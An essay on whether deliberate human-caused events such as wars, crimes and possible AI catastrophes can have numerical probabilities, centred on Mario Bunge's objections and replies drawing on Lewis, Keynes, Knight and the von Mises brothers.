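# Whether deliberate human-caused catastrophes can have probabilities

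## What a probability can describe

People publish probabilities for wars, terrorist attacks and catastrophes that artificial intelligence might cause, all of which depend on human decisions. An example is "There is a 10% probability that this government will start a war within ten years." The physicist and philosopher Mario Bunge held that only chance events have probabilities, so the 10% would be an opinion presented as a probability. Others think such a figure states how strongly a person believes something, and some add that such beliefs can be tested. The disagreement is partly about what "probability" means. The sentence about the government has at least four readings, and it can be true on one and false or meaningless on another.

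The mathematics is common ground. The Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov gave the standard axioms in 1933. In their simplest form there are three:

- P(A) ≥ 0 for every event A.
- The probability that some possible outcome or other occurs is 1.
- If A and B cannot both happen, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

These axioms constrain how probabilities relate to one another. Someone who gives the war 10% must give its absence 90%. They also cannot give 15% to the government starting a war against its northern neighbour, because that is one way it could start a war. But the axioms don't determine the 10% itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* points out that infinitely many functions satisfy them for the throw of a die, and only one of those functions describes a fair die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) adds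 that quantities unrelated to probability also satisfy them, including suitably scaled mass, length, area and volume. The axioms therefore leave open what a probability measures, and philosophers have given several answers.

### Four readings of the 10%

One answer is that a probability is a proportion. The Victorian logician John Venn, writing about births of boys and girls, said that probability "is nothing but that proportion". On this view, the 10% is true if one in ten of some class of governments starts a war within ten years, and false otherwise, whatever anyone believes. But "this government" will live through the coming decade only once, and a class with one member can only have a frequency of 0 or 1. Richard von Mises, who defined probabilities as the limits of frequencies in endless sequences of trials, accepted that a single case has no probability. He wrote that the phrase "probability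 of death", applied to a single person, "has no meaning at all for us". By his standard, the sentence about the war is neither true nor false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that his standard excludes more than he acknowledged, since a million people are also a finite group and every real sequence of trials ends.

Propensity theorists treat a probability as an objective tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome. Charles Sanders Peirce had the idea by 1910, when he wrote that a die has a "would-be" much as a man has a habit, and Karl Popper developed it in the 1950s to make sense of statements about single radium atoms. On this reading, the 10% can apply to a single event: it is true if the government, with its ministers, army and quarrels, has a 10% tendency to start a war this decade, whatever anyone knows about it. Some propensity theorists, though, assign propensities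 only to repeatable conditions and the frequencies they would produce, and nobody can rerun a decade of politics. Single-case propensities are also hard to check, because neither war nor peace would refute the 10%. The philosopher Donald Gillies called such claims "metaphysical rather than scientific" for that reason.

Paul Humphreys noticed a further difficulty with treating probabilities as propensities. A sick patient may have some tendency to test positive, but it makes no sense to say that a positive test has a tendency to have come from a sick patient. Probability theory allows conditional probabilities to be reversed in this way, and anyone watching a possible war needs to reverse them. Someone who sees troops gathering at a border and asks how probable it is that the ministers have already decided to fight does not seem to be asking about a propensity.

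On the evidential reading, the 10% measures how strongly the available evidence supports the statement that the government will start a war. Timothy Williamson, who defends this idea, distinguishes such support from both the physical chance of the event and anyone's actual belief, since everyone may be irrationally certain of something the evidence counts against. The figure is true if the evidence supports the statement to that degree. It can apply to a single event, and it is relative to a body of evidence, so a foreign minister and a newspaper reader may give different figures and both be right.

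Whether evidence really fixes a number is much less clear. Rudolf Carnap, who worked longest on the problem, derived a formula for cases where an observer has seen *s* instances, each of one of *k* kinds, and kind *j* has come up *s*ⱼ times. The probability that the next instance is of kind *j* is

(*s*ⱼ + λ/*k*) / (*s* + λ),

where λ is a positive number that sets how slowly the evidence moves the estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that there are three kinds of decade (peaceful ones, ones in which others attack the country, and ones in which its government starts a war) and that the country has been through seven decades, none of the last kind. With λ = 3 the formula gives exactly 10% for a war of the government's making in the next decade. With λ = 1 it gives about 4%, and with λ = 12 about 21%. The seven decades do not tell anyone which λ to use, and Carnap himself ended with a whole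 range of permissible formulas. Frank Ramsey had objected to an earlier version of the theory, that of John Maynard Keynes, on simpler grounds. He could not see these relations of support, he said, and other people disagreed about them.

Ramsey proposed instead that probabilities are credences, a person's degrees of belief in statements, given as numbers from 0 to 1. On this reading, the 10% is true if the speaker is that confident and false if the speaker is bluffing and privately thinks 40%, whether or not war comes. Credences can attach to any event, repeated or not. Their defenders argue that rational credences obey the axioms, partly because a person whose credences break them could accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But if consistency and a rule for taking in new evidence were the only limits, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a person could be certain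 that a particular sentence rules the universe and break no rule. Many who accept this reading therefore add further constraints.

Frequencies and propensities are facts about the world outside anyone's mind, whereas evidence and credence depend on the information someone has. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Patrick Maher. A coin has either two heads or two tails, and you have no idea which. Asked for the probability of heads, some people answer one half and others answer "0 or 1, but I don't know which". Both are right, because the first answer describes the evidence and the second describes the coin's propensity. Similarly, if a government's ministers have secretly and firmly resolved never to attack, its propensity to start a war may be close to zero even when outsiders' evidence supports a probability of 10%.

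### Caused, chosen and unique

A chance process is one whose outcomes vary at random, whatever anyone knows about it. In some versions of quantum mechanics, for example, a system's wave function, which describes its state, has a chance at any moment of collapsing into a narrower one. Loewer's *Objective Chance* treats the existence and size of such chances as matters of objective fact. A deliberate act, such as ordering an attack, is one that someone chooses for reasons. People who refuse to give a probability for a deliberate act often offer three reasons together: the act has causes, a person chooses it, and it will happen only once. But ordinary events can have some of these features without the others.

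A thrown die may obey the laws of mechanics, so that its starting position and spin determine the result before it lands. Pierre-Simon Laplace believed that everything is determined in this way, even the path of a molecule of air, and that probability measures human ignorance. *Exposition of the Theory of Chances and Probabilities* (Cournot, 2013), the English translation of an 1843 book, argues that randomness exists in the world even though events have causes. For Cournot, a random event is one where independent chains of causes meet.

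Philosophers still disagree about whether a fully caused event can have an objective chance between 0 and 1. David Lewis thought it could not. Barry Loewer thinks it can, because the best overall theory of a deterministic world may include a probability distribution over its starting conditions. Gallow also defends such chances in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*, and gets a probability of about one half that a spun roulette wheel stops on black. Whichever view is right, people assign probabilities to dice rolls. Anyone who refuses to assign one to a war only because wars have causes should also refuse to assign one to a dice roll, since dice rolls have causes too.

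An event can have a probability even if it depends on people's choices. People make telephone calls deliberately and for their own reasons, but an engineer who has counted the calls on past Monday mornings can say how likely it is that more than a thousand will come in between nine and ten next Monday. The same is true of one person's choices. Kyburg (2013), in *Objective Probability*, asks whether his friend Sam will be at home this evening. The answer depends on whether there is a good Western in town and whether Sam has a chemistry examination tomorrow. But someone who has known Sam for years also has a rough idea of how often he goes to the cinema on a weeknight, and can use it to estimate how likely he is to be at home.

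An asteroid strike involves no choice and may have no precedent. A particular asteroid will either hit the Earth on a particular date or miss it, but astronomers can still calculate the probability of a collision. They take the orbits that fit their measurements, weight each by how well it fits, and work out the weighted share that end in a collision. This probability comes from a model of the asteroid's motion and of the measurement errors, so it doesn't require a record of earlier strikes.

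Kyburg argued that every event is unique and also belongs to kinds. He was replying to Louis Narens, who had written that the uncertainties soldiers meet in war, like those of business, are not repeatable. Nobody can repeat a particular coin toss, with its own time, place and spin, but people treat tosses as repeatable because they have learned which features matter. This is a good answer to the claim that unique events cannot have probabilities, but some kinds are more informative than others. Sam has had hundreds of weeknights, while a government may have faced two or three crises that resemble the present one, and historians may not agree on which they were.

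### Which group to count

That disagreement is an instance of the reference-class problem. A reference class is the set of past cases whose frequency is used to estimate the probability of a new case, and most cases belong to many such sets. Suppose that half of the men in some country live to 80, and that 70% of its non-smokers do. Both rates may be accurate, but they give different probabilities that a particular male non-smoker will live to 80. Counting only male non-smokers would help, if the figures exist. But the man also has a job, a family history and a home town, and each added detail shrinks the group until he is the only one left in it.

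Kyburg proposed using the smallest class for which there are statistics. The simplest version of his rule gives no number when two classes have different rates and neither contains the other, as with men and non-smokers. To cover such cases, he allowed the statistics to be ranges. Every statement then has a probability, though in the worst case it is the whole range from 0 to 1. People who don't define probability as frequency also face this problem. Those who believe in evidential probability must decide which evidence is relevant, and Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, remarks that it is unclear how to do this without already appealing to probabilities. A government might be a democracy, a nuclear power and a party to a border dispute. If the rates differ between those groups, a forecaster who reports 10% has chosen one rate or combined several, and readers need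 to know how.

### When the chance is known, and when it is not

In some cases there is an agreed route from the world to a credence. If you know that a coin has a one-half chance of landing heads, you should be 50% confident that it will. Lewis called himself a subjectivist about probability, but he saw no reason why credence and objective chance could not live side by side. "We need not make war against other conceptions of probability", wrote Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*. His Principal Principle connects the two. Masterton (2013), in *Understanding Admissibility*, gives the original wording, which comes to this:

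C(*A* | *X* and *E*) = *x*

Here *X* is the proposition that the chance of *A* at a given time is *x*, and *E* is any other admissible evidence. *C* is a reasonable initial credence function, meaning the credences a rational person might have before learning anything. As the seminar notes *Lewis on chance* explain, an ideally rational person forms later beliefs by updating such credences on the evidence. Roughly, evidence is admissible if it bears on *A* only by bearing on the chance of *A*. Someone who has seen a fair coin land heads has inadmissible evidence, and should be certain of heads even though the chance was one half.

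No one knows the chance of the war. If a chance exists, Lewis's principle still has some use, because it makes a credence in the war an average of the possible chances, each weighted by how likely one thinks it is. An analyst who is evenly split between a 5% chance and a 15% chance should have a credence of 10%. So should one who is 90% sure that the chance is 0 and 10% sure that it is 1. These analysts report the same number despite having quite different views of the world, and Lewis's principle does not determine what weights either should use.

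The principle of indifference could fill the gap by giving equal probability to alternatives when no known reason favours one over another, but its answers depend on how the possibilities are divided. War gets a probability of one half if the alternatives are "war" and "no war", but two thirds if war is split into war by land and war by sea. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) also rejects the idea that Lewis's rule already commits anyone to indifference. If an order to attack is not the outcome of a chance process, there may be no chance for a credence to match, and although one can still have a credence, it needs some other support.

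### Meaning and warrant

Suppose a passenger on a bus says there is a 10% probability of war. As a report of her credence, the statement has a clear meaning and may well be true, but it gives the other passengers no reason to plan around the figure. It lacks warrant, which is the evidence, model or track record that entitles others to rely on a stated probability. If it turns out that she has spent years studying comparable governments and that her earlier forecasts did well, the statement gains warrant without changing its meaning.

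An objective chance, where one exists and people know it, directly warrants a degree of belief. Hugh Mellor, quoted at the head of *Conditional Chance and Warranted Credence*, held that to claim a chance is to claim that objective features of the world make some degrees of belief more reasonable than others. Good statistics can also warrant a number even when people dispute what it means. A mortality table may be an excellent guide to how many of an insurer's customers will die next year, but von Mises would still have denied that any one customer has a probability of dying.

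Philosophers disagree about how far the two questions can be separated. Wesley Salmon required any interpretation of probability to allow some way, at least in principle, of finding out what the probabilities are, since otherwise the concept would be useless. Williamson resists demands to define probability in terms of measurement, and accepts a notion that is vague but powerful for building theories. In practice, the distinction determines what would answer a critic. A long record of good forecasts on similar questions answers a critic who says that a forecaster made up the 10%, but not one who holds, with Bunge, that a decision to go to war has no probability for the forecaster to get right.

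## Bunge's rule that only chance events have probabilities

Mario Bunge held that someone who gives a war a 10% probability is estimating a quantity that does not exist. Bunge, an Argentine who taught at McGill University, had been writing about chance since *What Is Chance?* (1951) and set out his theory of probability in *Four concepts of probability* (1981). In *Bayesianism* (2008), an article in the *International Review of Victimology*, he used that theory to argue against the use of probabilities in courts, medicine and engineering. He used "Bayesianism" to mean the view that probabilities are credences, and in *Subjective Probabilities* (2012) he still held that this view makes probability a matter of opinion.

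### The argument

Bunge treated the axioms of probability as pure mathematics about sets, so a scientist who applies them has to decide what the sets stand for. In 1981 he proposed that they stand for the states of a real thing, such as an atom, or for changes in its state. The probability of a state is then the strength of the thing's tendency to be in it. This is a propensity theory, and it covers single cases. Bunge wrote that an excited atom has a definite probability of decaying within the next second, whether or not anyone counts decays in a large collection of similar atoms. He rejected Popper's version of the theory because it tied propensities to experimental set-ups, which would make them useless to astrophysicists.

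His case against probabilities for human acts and disasters can be put in four steps:

1. A probability measures an objective possibility, that is, how strongly something tends to happen.
2. Only random processes involve such tendencies.
3. Crimes, wars and other disasters do not come from random processes. They are links in chains of causes, or people bring them about deliberately.
4. So crimes, wars and other disasters have no probabilities.

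In 2008, Bunge named disasters including computer crashes, bankruptcies, hurricanes, epidemics, wars, bank robberies and murders, and wrote that all of them are "nonrandom events, hence unaccountable in probabilistic terms". Elsewhere in the article he added elections, harvests, rainfall and Armageddon. He also objected to the percentages in weather forecasts, because meteorologists base them on weather records, satellite images and measurements of moving weather systems, and have no developed theory of weather as a random process.

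Bunge still allowed people to discuss uncertain events. He let criminologists report how often people of a given age commit a given type of crime. In court, he would replace "He probably committed the crime" with "It is likely that he committed the crime", without letting anyone put a number on the likelihood. He spoke of the "likelihood" of facts and the "plausibility" of hypotheses, using both words in their everyday sense rather than the technical, numerical sense that statisticians give "likelihood". He also tolerated rough personal estimates of objective probabilities, much as a carpenter might guess a length before measuring it. On this view, a physicist may guess at the probability that an atom will decay, but an analyst cannot do the same for a war, because a war has no objective probability to estimate.

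### Whether credences can be probabilities

In 1981 Bunge claimed that once the sets in the axioms stand for facts, propensity is the only interpretation left. People who treat probabilities as credences can grant this, since they take the sets to stand for statements. *Reality and Probability in Mario Bunge's Treatise* (Paty 1990), a sympathetic account that deals mainly with physics, credits Bunge with separating the mathematics clearly from its interpretations. It also quotes Bunge's 1985 remark that his definitions "contain a covert assumption", which is that the items with probabilities are random facts. So the rule that only random events have probabilities is an addition to the mathematics, and Bunge needed other reasons to exclude credences.

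One of Bunge's reasons for rejecting credences as probabilities was that the formula Pr(*x*) = *y* has no place for a person, although different people have different credences. But his own example of two keys weakens this objection. In the example, you are in the dark with the keys to your house and office, and cannot tell them apart. Bunge says that your probability of choosing the right key for either door is one half, and that this is an objective property of you, the keys and the locks together. Someone who could tell the keys apart by touch might have a different probability. He compares this with motion, which is real even though it is relative to a frame of reference. If a probability can depend on what a person is able to feel in the dark, then the absence of a person from the formula is no reason to reject credences. Bunge could still say that choosing blindly is a random process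 and that a crime is not, but that argument relies on randomness rather than on the formula.

Bunge also argued from psychology that probability theory is not a true theory of belief, because experiments by Daniel Kahneman and others show that people's judgments often break its axioms. He was right that the theory does not describe how people think. But its defenders usually offer it as a standard for rational belief, and people's errors do not refute that standard, just as mistakes in addition do not refute arithmetic. Bunge had anticipated this reply in 1981, complaining that it saves the theory from refutation only by making it impossible to confirm.

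The 2008 article adds a supposed counterexample, in which someone doubts that either liberty or equality is good alone but firmly believes that the two are good together. Bunge took this to show that a belief in "*A* and *B*" can be stronger than a belief in *A*, which the axioms forbid. However, "liberty and equality are good in combination" is a different statement from "liberty is good, and equality is good". Anyone confident of the second statement has to be at least as confident that liberty is good.

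Bunge's complaint that credences, or degrees of belief, are untestable is more about whether they are justified than whether they are meaningful. He quoted the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, who said that the facts can neither prove nor disprove a probability that merely measures someone's belief. That is true of a single credence strictly between 0 and 1, and credences may obey the axioms of probability and still be arbitrary. But researchers can score a long series of political forecasts against what happened.

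### The cast die and the defendant

While a gambler shakes the cup, each face of a die has a one-sixth chance of coming up. Bunge argued that once the die has landed, a gambler who has not yet looked has no right to say that the probability of an ace is one sixth. He saw chance as a feature of the world that disappears when the random process ends, and by then the die either shows an ace or it doesn't. Kary (2019) describes this as Bunge's settled view in *On Leaving as Little to Chance as Possible*, a chapter in a book marking Bunge's centenary.

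Bunge was right that a die no longer has a one-sixth propensity to show an ace once it has landed. But a gambler who has to bet before looking still needs to know which odds to accept. If he bets on 600 unseen dice, about 100 will show an ace, just as if he had bet before the throws. One sixth therefore remains a well-warranted credence until he learns something about how the die fell, and it is the credence that Lewis's Principal Principle recommends.

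Kary reports that Bunge reasoned similarly about the Monty Hall problem. A game-show host hides a prize behind one of three doors, and a contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens a different door with nothing behind it and lets the contestant switch. Bunge held that no chance is involved and that it makes no sense to speak of the probability of winning. But wherever the host hides the prize, contestants who pick their first door at random will win about two thirds of their games if they always switch and about one third if they never do. Bunge could accept those frequencies, but a contestant who plays only once still needs to know whether to switch.

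Discussing a defendant, Bunge said that crimes are "either committed or not committed", and that they result from deliberate actions. The first remark applies to any past event, including the fall of a die, so it gives no special reason to deny that crimes have probabilities. It is also less useful for a war that may or may not begin next year. To show that such a war has no probability, Bunge had to rely on the war having causes or on someone choosing to start it.

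Bunge was willing to let a court hear how often people with the defendant's characteristics commit such crimes, but he warned against drawing conclusions about one person from a group. Nearly half of the world's people are Asian, he pointed out, and nobody concludes that an Icelandic woman has a 50% probability of giving birth to an Asian child. This is a good warning about reference classes, since births to Icelandic women would be a much better class. But Bunge also had to decide which of the defendant's characteristics mattered before he could cite any frequency.

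Bunge's worry about courts is more persuasive when it is about whether a probability is justified. He noted that Texas law asked jurors to consider whether there was "a probability" that a defendant would commit further violent crimes, and that nobody told them how to evaluate it. A juror who answered "75%" might be reporting a sincere credence, but would have little justification for the number. Risinger (2013), in *Reservations about likelihood ratios (and some other aspects of forensic 'Bayesianism')*, is also concerned with the limits of what forensic scientists can achieve by invoking "subjective" probabilities. Unlike Bunge, he allows that all probabilities are subjective in a sense, because they all depend on minds. One can therefore doubt a number offered in court without holding that guilt has no probability.

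### The space shuttle

Bunge thought that this misuse of probability could lead to deaths. His example was the "probabilistic" risk assessments that, he said, NASA's managers had used for the space shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia*, which both broke up in flight, killing their crews. He argued that parts of a machine fail through a chain of causes, so it was inappropriate to assign probabilities to their failure.

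The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of *Challenger* in January 1986. In *Personal observations on the reliability of the Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he found that estimates of the probability of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the higher figures and the managers the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 270 years and expected to lose only one.

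NASA went on to fly 135 shuttle missions in all. It lost *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, which is one loss for every 67 or 68 flights. To compare the two estimates with this record, suppose that every flight carried the same risk *p* and that the flights were independent. The probability of losing at least two shuttles in 135 flights is then

1 − (1 − *p*)¹³⁵ − 135*p*(1 − *p*)¹³⁴.

The result is about 39% if *p* is 1 in 100, and just under one in a million if *p* is 1 in 100,000. The real risk varied because NASA changed the shuttle after each accident, and two losses are too few to estimate the rate precisely. But they are enough to show that the managers' estimate was far too low and that the engineers' was reasonable.

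NASA's use of probability was also more limited than Bunge suggested. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, NASA adopted quantitative risk assessment late, and analysts assessed the shuttle as a whole qualitatively, using numbers only for particular subsystems. Judging the safety of the whole vehicle without numbers is close to what Bunge recommended. The fault lay in a bad estimate, which was clear enough but had very little justification.

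### Telephone calls, epidemics and wars

Bunge's 2008 list of events he accepted as genuinely random contains quantum tunnelling, gene mutation and random sampling, but also the drips of a leaky tap, the distribution of weeds in a cultivated plot, and the arrival of calls at a telephone exchange. Taps drip and weeds grow for physical reasons, so Bunge's own examples count, as dice rolls do, against denying that wars have probabilities merely because they have causes.

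Silva (2013) makes a similar point about death in *En defensa de la racionalidad bayesiana*, a reply to Bunge's 2012 book on medical philosophy. Silva says that every death has a cause, but nobody knows in advance when or where a given person will die, so it is natural to speak of the probability that the person will die within a certain period.

The telephone calls raise a problem for Bunge's appeal to deliberate action, because someone chooses to make each of them. Calls can still behave like a random process when many people decide separately and each of them has only a small probability of calling in a given minute. The number of calls then roughly follows a Poisson distribution. If the average is λ calls a minute, the probability of exactly *k* calls in a minute is

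*e*^(−λ) λ^*k* / *k*!.

When an exchange receives an average of three calls a minute, about 5% of minutes will have no calls and about 8% will have six or more. An engineer can check these figures against the exchange's records.

So deliberate acts can form a chance process in aggregate, but it doesn't follow that a single order to attack has a probability. The Poisson formula works because most callers pay no attention to each other, and it fails when a storm sends everybody to the telephone at once. An international crisis is more like the storm, because the few people making the decisions are watching each other.

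Bunge might reply that only the stream of calls is random and that the individual decisions are not. According to Paty, Bunge held that chance in the physics of gases is an emergent property, which the system has even though the individual molecules do not. Calls could be random at the exchange in the same way. But a government is also a system, made up of ministers, officers and officials, and several rival governments form a larger one. If chance can emerge from many callers' decisions, one would have to study how governments behave to find out whether it can also emerge from theirs, even though each minister acts for reasons.

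Bunge also accepted probabilities of contagion, and of someone's moving up or down a social hierarchy for reasons other than merit. In 1981 he had included the probability of surviving to a certain age. These are hard to reconcile with his later list of nonrandom disasters, which includes epidemics and early death. An epidemic is a series of contagions. Suppose that each infected person meets two new people and infects each of them with a probability of 3/4, independently of the other. Let *q* be the probability that an outbreak starting with one person eventually dies out. Each of that person's two contacts must either escape infection or start a chain of infections that dies out, so

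*q* = (1/4 + 3*q*/4)².

The relevant solution is *q* = 1/9, so the probability that the outbreak continues as long as there are new people to infect is 8/9. Anyone who accepts the contagion probabilities in this model must also accept a probability for the epidemic.

By 2012 Bunge had moved the boundary. In the book that Silva criticises, he described meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, as the only genuinely random process in living things, although four years earlier he had listed gene mutation as random too. He also told doctors to speak of frequencies and avoid the word "probability". His general definition of randomness doesn't help settle where the boundary should be. Kary quotes a passage from 1983 in which Bunge says that a sequence of events is random if every event in it has a definite probability, and is otherwise chaotic or causal. By that definition, it is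 trivially true that only random events have probabilities. But nobody could use the rule to find out whether wars have probabilities, because they would already need to know that to say whether wars are random.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* questions the wider assumption that chance and randomness always go together. A fair coin can land heads ten times in a row by chance, although the sequence has an obvious pattern. The digits of π pass many statistical tests for randomness, but every digit is mathematically determined.

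Bunge had a stronger case against particular models that assume randomness. Some ecologists had modelled species loss as random, and he cited 2004 work by the ecologist David Raffaelli indicating that ecosystems decline faster than such models predict. Removing species at random treats them all alike, when some matter much more than others. Modelling terrorist attacks as random accidents could be a similar mistake, since attackers can look for the target where they will do the most damage. But Raffaelli's work counts against models in which every species is equally likely to disappear. A model could avoid that assumption and still be probabilistic, for example by giving rare species a higher probability of extinction than common ones.

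### Bayes' theorem and the HIV test

Anyone who revises a credence in the light of evidence normally does so with Bayes' theorem:

P(*A* | *B*) = P(*B* | *A*) × P(*A*) / P(*B*).

Bunge accepted this as mathematics, but he thought it should be used only when one random process can lead from *A* to *B*, another can lead from *B* to *A*, and three of the four probabilities are known. He argued that people who use the theorem more freely get absurd results, and his main example was AIDS.

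In the example, a person has tested positive for HIV, and a Bayesian wants to know the probability that this person has AIDS or will soon develop it. Bunge supposes that the Bayesian will set P(HIV) at 1, because of the test, and P(HIV | AIDS) at 1, because everyone with AIDS has HIV. Bayes' theorem then reduces to P(AIDS | HIV) = P(AIDS). Bunge says this is false, since HIV is necessary for AIDS but not sufficient. Some people live with the virus for many years without developing AIDS.

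An invented population shows where the objection goes wrong. Take 1,000 people, of whom 10 have HIV and 4 of those 10 have AIDS. To keep things simple, consider only whether a person has AIDS now, and assume that the test makes no errors. For someone picked at random who has not yet taken the test, P(HIV) is 0.01 and P(AIDS) is 0.004. The theorem gives

P(AIDS | HIV) = 1 × 0.004 / 0.01 = 0.4.

This is the right answer, because 4 of the 10 people with HIV have AIDS. If the person tests positive, P(HIV) rises to 1 and P(AIDS) rises from 0.004 to 0.4, because the person is now known to be one of the 10. The theorem again gives 0.4. The result is absurd only if someone combines the new P(HIV) with the old P(AIDS).

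| Figures used | P(HIV) | P(AIDS) | P(HIV given AIDS) | Result for P(AIDS given HIV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from before the test | 0.01 | 0.004 | 1 | 0.4 |
| All from after the test | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| HIV from after, AIDS from before | 1 | 0.004 | 1 | 0.004 |

The equation that Bunge called false is therefore true after the test. It also does not imply that HIV is sufficient for AIDS, which would require P(AIDS | HIV) to be 1.

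Silva found the same mistake, explaining that Bunge had not decided whether he was calculating probabilities for everyone or only for people with HIV. In Silva's example, 3% of a population have AIDS, and 2% of the rest carry the virus. Learning that someone carries the virus raises the probability that they have AIDS from 3% to 61%.

Kary points out that real tests sometimes give false positives, which further complicates Bunge's version. He also suggests that Bunge may eventually have seen the problem, because in 2010 he raised a different objection. Bunge now said that the calculation was useless because people need to know how infection and immunity work, which they can learn only from scientific research. Such research is needed, but a doctor may have to advise a patient before it is finished, and in the meantime it is useful to know that 40% of people with a positive test have AIDS.

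Bunge also claimed that a Bayesian might be tempted to give a positive probability to a dead person's becoming alive. If "alive" and "dead" describe one person at one moment, they exclude each other, and Bayes's theorem gives a probability of zero. If they refer to different times, the probability can be positive without implying resurrection, as when we ask how likely it is that someone who was dead in 2020 was alive in 2000.

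The confusion comes from treating every conditional probability as a tendency to pass from one state to another, as Bunge did in 1981. By 2008 he thought the example of death refuted the idea that transition probabilities are conditional probabilities. The example is a reason to distinguish the two, and it doesn't affect Bayes' theorem.

### Numbers for events that are not random

Silva thinks that Bunge's basic mistake was to treat "subjective" as meaning "arbitrary". His example is bookmakers who take bets on whether the number of goals in a football match will be odd or even. They pay about 1.95 euros for each euro staked on the right result, slightly less than the 2 euros that would be fair if the two were equally likely. A bookmaker who arbitrarily gave an even number a probability of 20%, and kept the same margin, would have to offer 4.88 euros on even and 1.22 on odd. Customers would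 rush to bet on even, and the bookmaker would soon be ruined. Players score goals deliberately, and every goal has causes, but some probabilities for the total are clearly better than others.

Bookmakers' profits are weaker evidence than Silva suggests, because a bookmaker can make money by balancing the bets on each side without knowing the true chances. Football also provides thousands of earlier matches to learn from. Silva's stronger evidence is the example of Alan Turing, who used Bayesian methods to help break the German Enigma cipher during the Second World War. The Enigma machine followed fixed rules, and by the time the codebreakers had a message, its author had already chosen the words. So the probabilities they used described what they knew about the message and the machine.

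For Silva, a probability model is legitimate if it helps to solve the problem it was built for. This tests whether using the model is justified, so Bunge could accept that its numbers are useful and still deny that they are probabilities. If he objected only to the word, analysts could call the numbers something else and keep using them. But he also said nobody should try to quantify the likelihood that a defendant is guilty, and that ban is much harder to defend when such numbers have helped people to place bets or read an enemy's messages.

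Bunge's list of disasters includes computer crashes but no catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence, so we can only infer what he would have said about estimates of one. Such a catastrophe might come from a company's decision to release a dangerous system, a fault in the system, or somebody's decision to misuse it. In his terms, these are all causal or deliberate, and he would probably have dismissed a 10% estimate as "a disguise of ignorance", as he did arbitrary numbers in general.

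Even so, his rule might allow probabilities for some steps that lead to a catastrophe. Many AI systems choose each word of an answer at random from a calculated distribution, and Bunge counted random sampling as a genuine chance process. He might have disputed this example, because computers usually make these draws with numbers that a fixed formula generates. If he accepted it, he would have to allow that a system has some probability of giving a particular dangerous answer, while denying that the company's decision to release the system had any probability.

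## A European war in the 1930s and the dispute over refusing a number

Bunge was not the first to deny that a war can have a numerical probability. In *The General Theory of Employment*, published in February 1937, two and a half years before Germany invaded Poland, the economist John Maynard Keynes gave the prospect of a European war as an example of something truly uncertain. The mathematician Richard von Mises had used a war between Germany and Liberia to mark the limits of his own theory. The views of two other economists, Frank Knight and Richard's brother Ludwig von Mises, also seem to rule out a number for either war. Their reasons differed. One can refuse a number because nothing else is enough like the war, because the war depends on people's choices, or because the evidence is too weak, and a good reply to one objection may not answer the others.

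### Wars that belong to no series

Richard von Mises, in *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, limited the theory of probability to mass phenomena and repetitive events, such as games of chance. He called a suitable series of observations a collective. Van den Hauwe (2011), in *John Maynard Keynes and Ludwig von Mises on Probability*, sets out the two conditions that a collective must meet. First, the frequency of an attribute must approach a limit, which is its probability. Second, the limit must stay the same in any part of the series picked out by a rule that selects each observation without using its result, which means that no gambling system can beat the series.

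Suppose someone treats the years of European history as a collective, marking each one "war" or "peace". Wars often last for several years, so a gambler who bet on war only in years that followed a war year would win a larger share of bets than one who bet on war every year. The series would therefore fail the second condition even if it went on for ever. Donald Gillies, whom van den Hauwe quotes, described a similar problem with economic data. Observations of one economy at close intervals influence each other, and observations from distant periods are not observations of the same kind of thing. The European series has both problems, since ministers in 1937 remembered 1914 and Europe in 1815 had no bombers.

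Richard von Mises concluded that his theory of probability did not apply to the question of whether Germany would some day fight Liberia. He said the same about the probability of winning a battle, and compared it to the "work" an actor does in reciting a part, which physicists cannot calculate with their concept of work. His objection is that a probability has no meaning for a unique event. The objection does not concern human choice, since his two conditions do not exclude choices that people make in large numbers.

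It also excludes much more than wars. The philosopher C. D. Broad, in *Critical Notices* (1937), a review of von Mises's book, observed that it rules out even a probability that the next throw of a die will be a six. Von Mises had supported his refusal with the reference-class problem, but Broad replied that this problem shows only that people should state the data they are using. If the only data are that a Mr Smith is an Englishman of 40, the death rate of such men can still measure his probability of dying within the year. The probability of a war could likewise be stated relative to a few facts about the two countries, but there would be far fewer past cases to count.

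### Bursting bottles and business decisions

Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) is about why competition does not eliminate profits. The Mises Institute's *The Limits of Numerical Probability* quotes his example of champagne. Some bottles burst, but a producer loses a nearly constant share of them and can treat the loss as a fixed cost. Building owners can do the same with fires by insuring together. Knight called such measurable contingencies risk. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory faces what he called uncertainty, because the situation is "so entirely unique" that there are no similar cases, or too few to tabulate. He added that this is true of most human conduct.

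Knight's objection combines uniqueness with lack of evidence. A longer record might help if there are too few similar cases, but more research will not produce any if none exist. He thought the manufacturer's estimate somewhat resembled a judgment of probability but was based on neither the symmetry of a die nor a table of past results.

He also tied measurement too closely to insurance. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses, each with a 1% probability of burning down this year, and the fires are independent. The insurer can expect about 100 fires and will almost always pay for between 70 and 130. Suppose instead that everyone agrees there is a 1% probability of a war that would destroy all 10,000 houses. The insurer will pay for either none of the houses or all of them, so it cannot turn the loss into a fixed cost. A business's inability to insure against a war is therefore not evidence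 that the war has no measurable probability.

### Acts of choice

Of the four, Ludwig von Mises put the most weight on human choice. In *Human Action* (1949), he wrote that natural phenomena people know too little about and "human acts of choice" both remain unpredictable. He distinguished two kinds of probability. In class probability, we know how a whole class of events behaves, but nothing about the individual event except that it belongs to the class. In case probability, we know some of the factors that will decide a particular event, but not others. He thought only class probability could be numerical. If someone said in 1944 that Roosevelt's chances of re-election were nine to one, this could not mean that Roosevelt would win nine out of ten such elections. According to the Mises Institute's study guide to the book, he regarded such numbers as metaphors.

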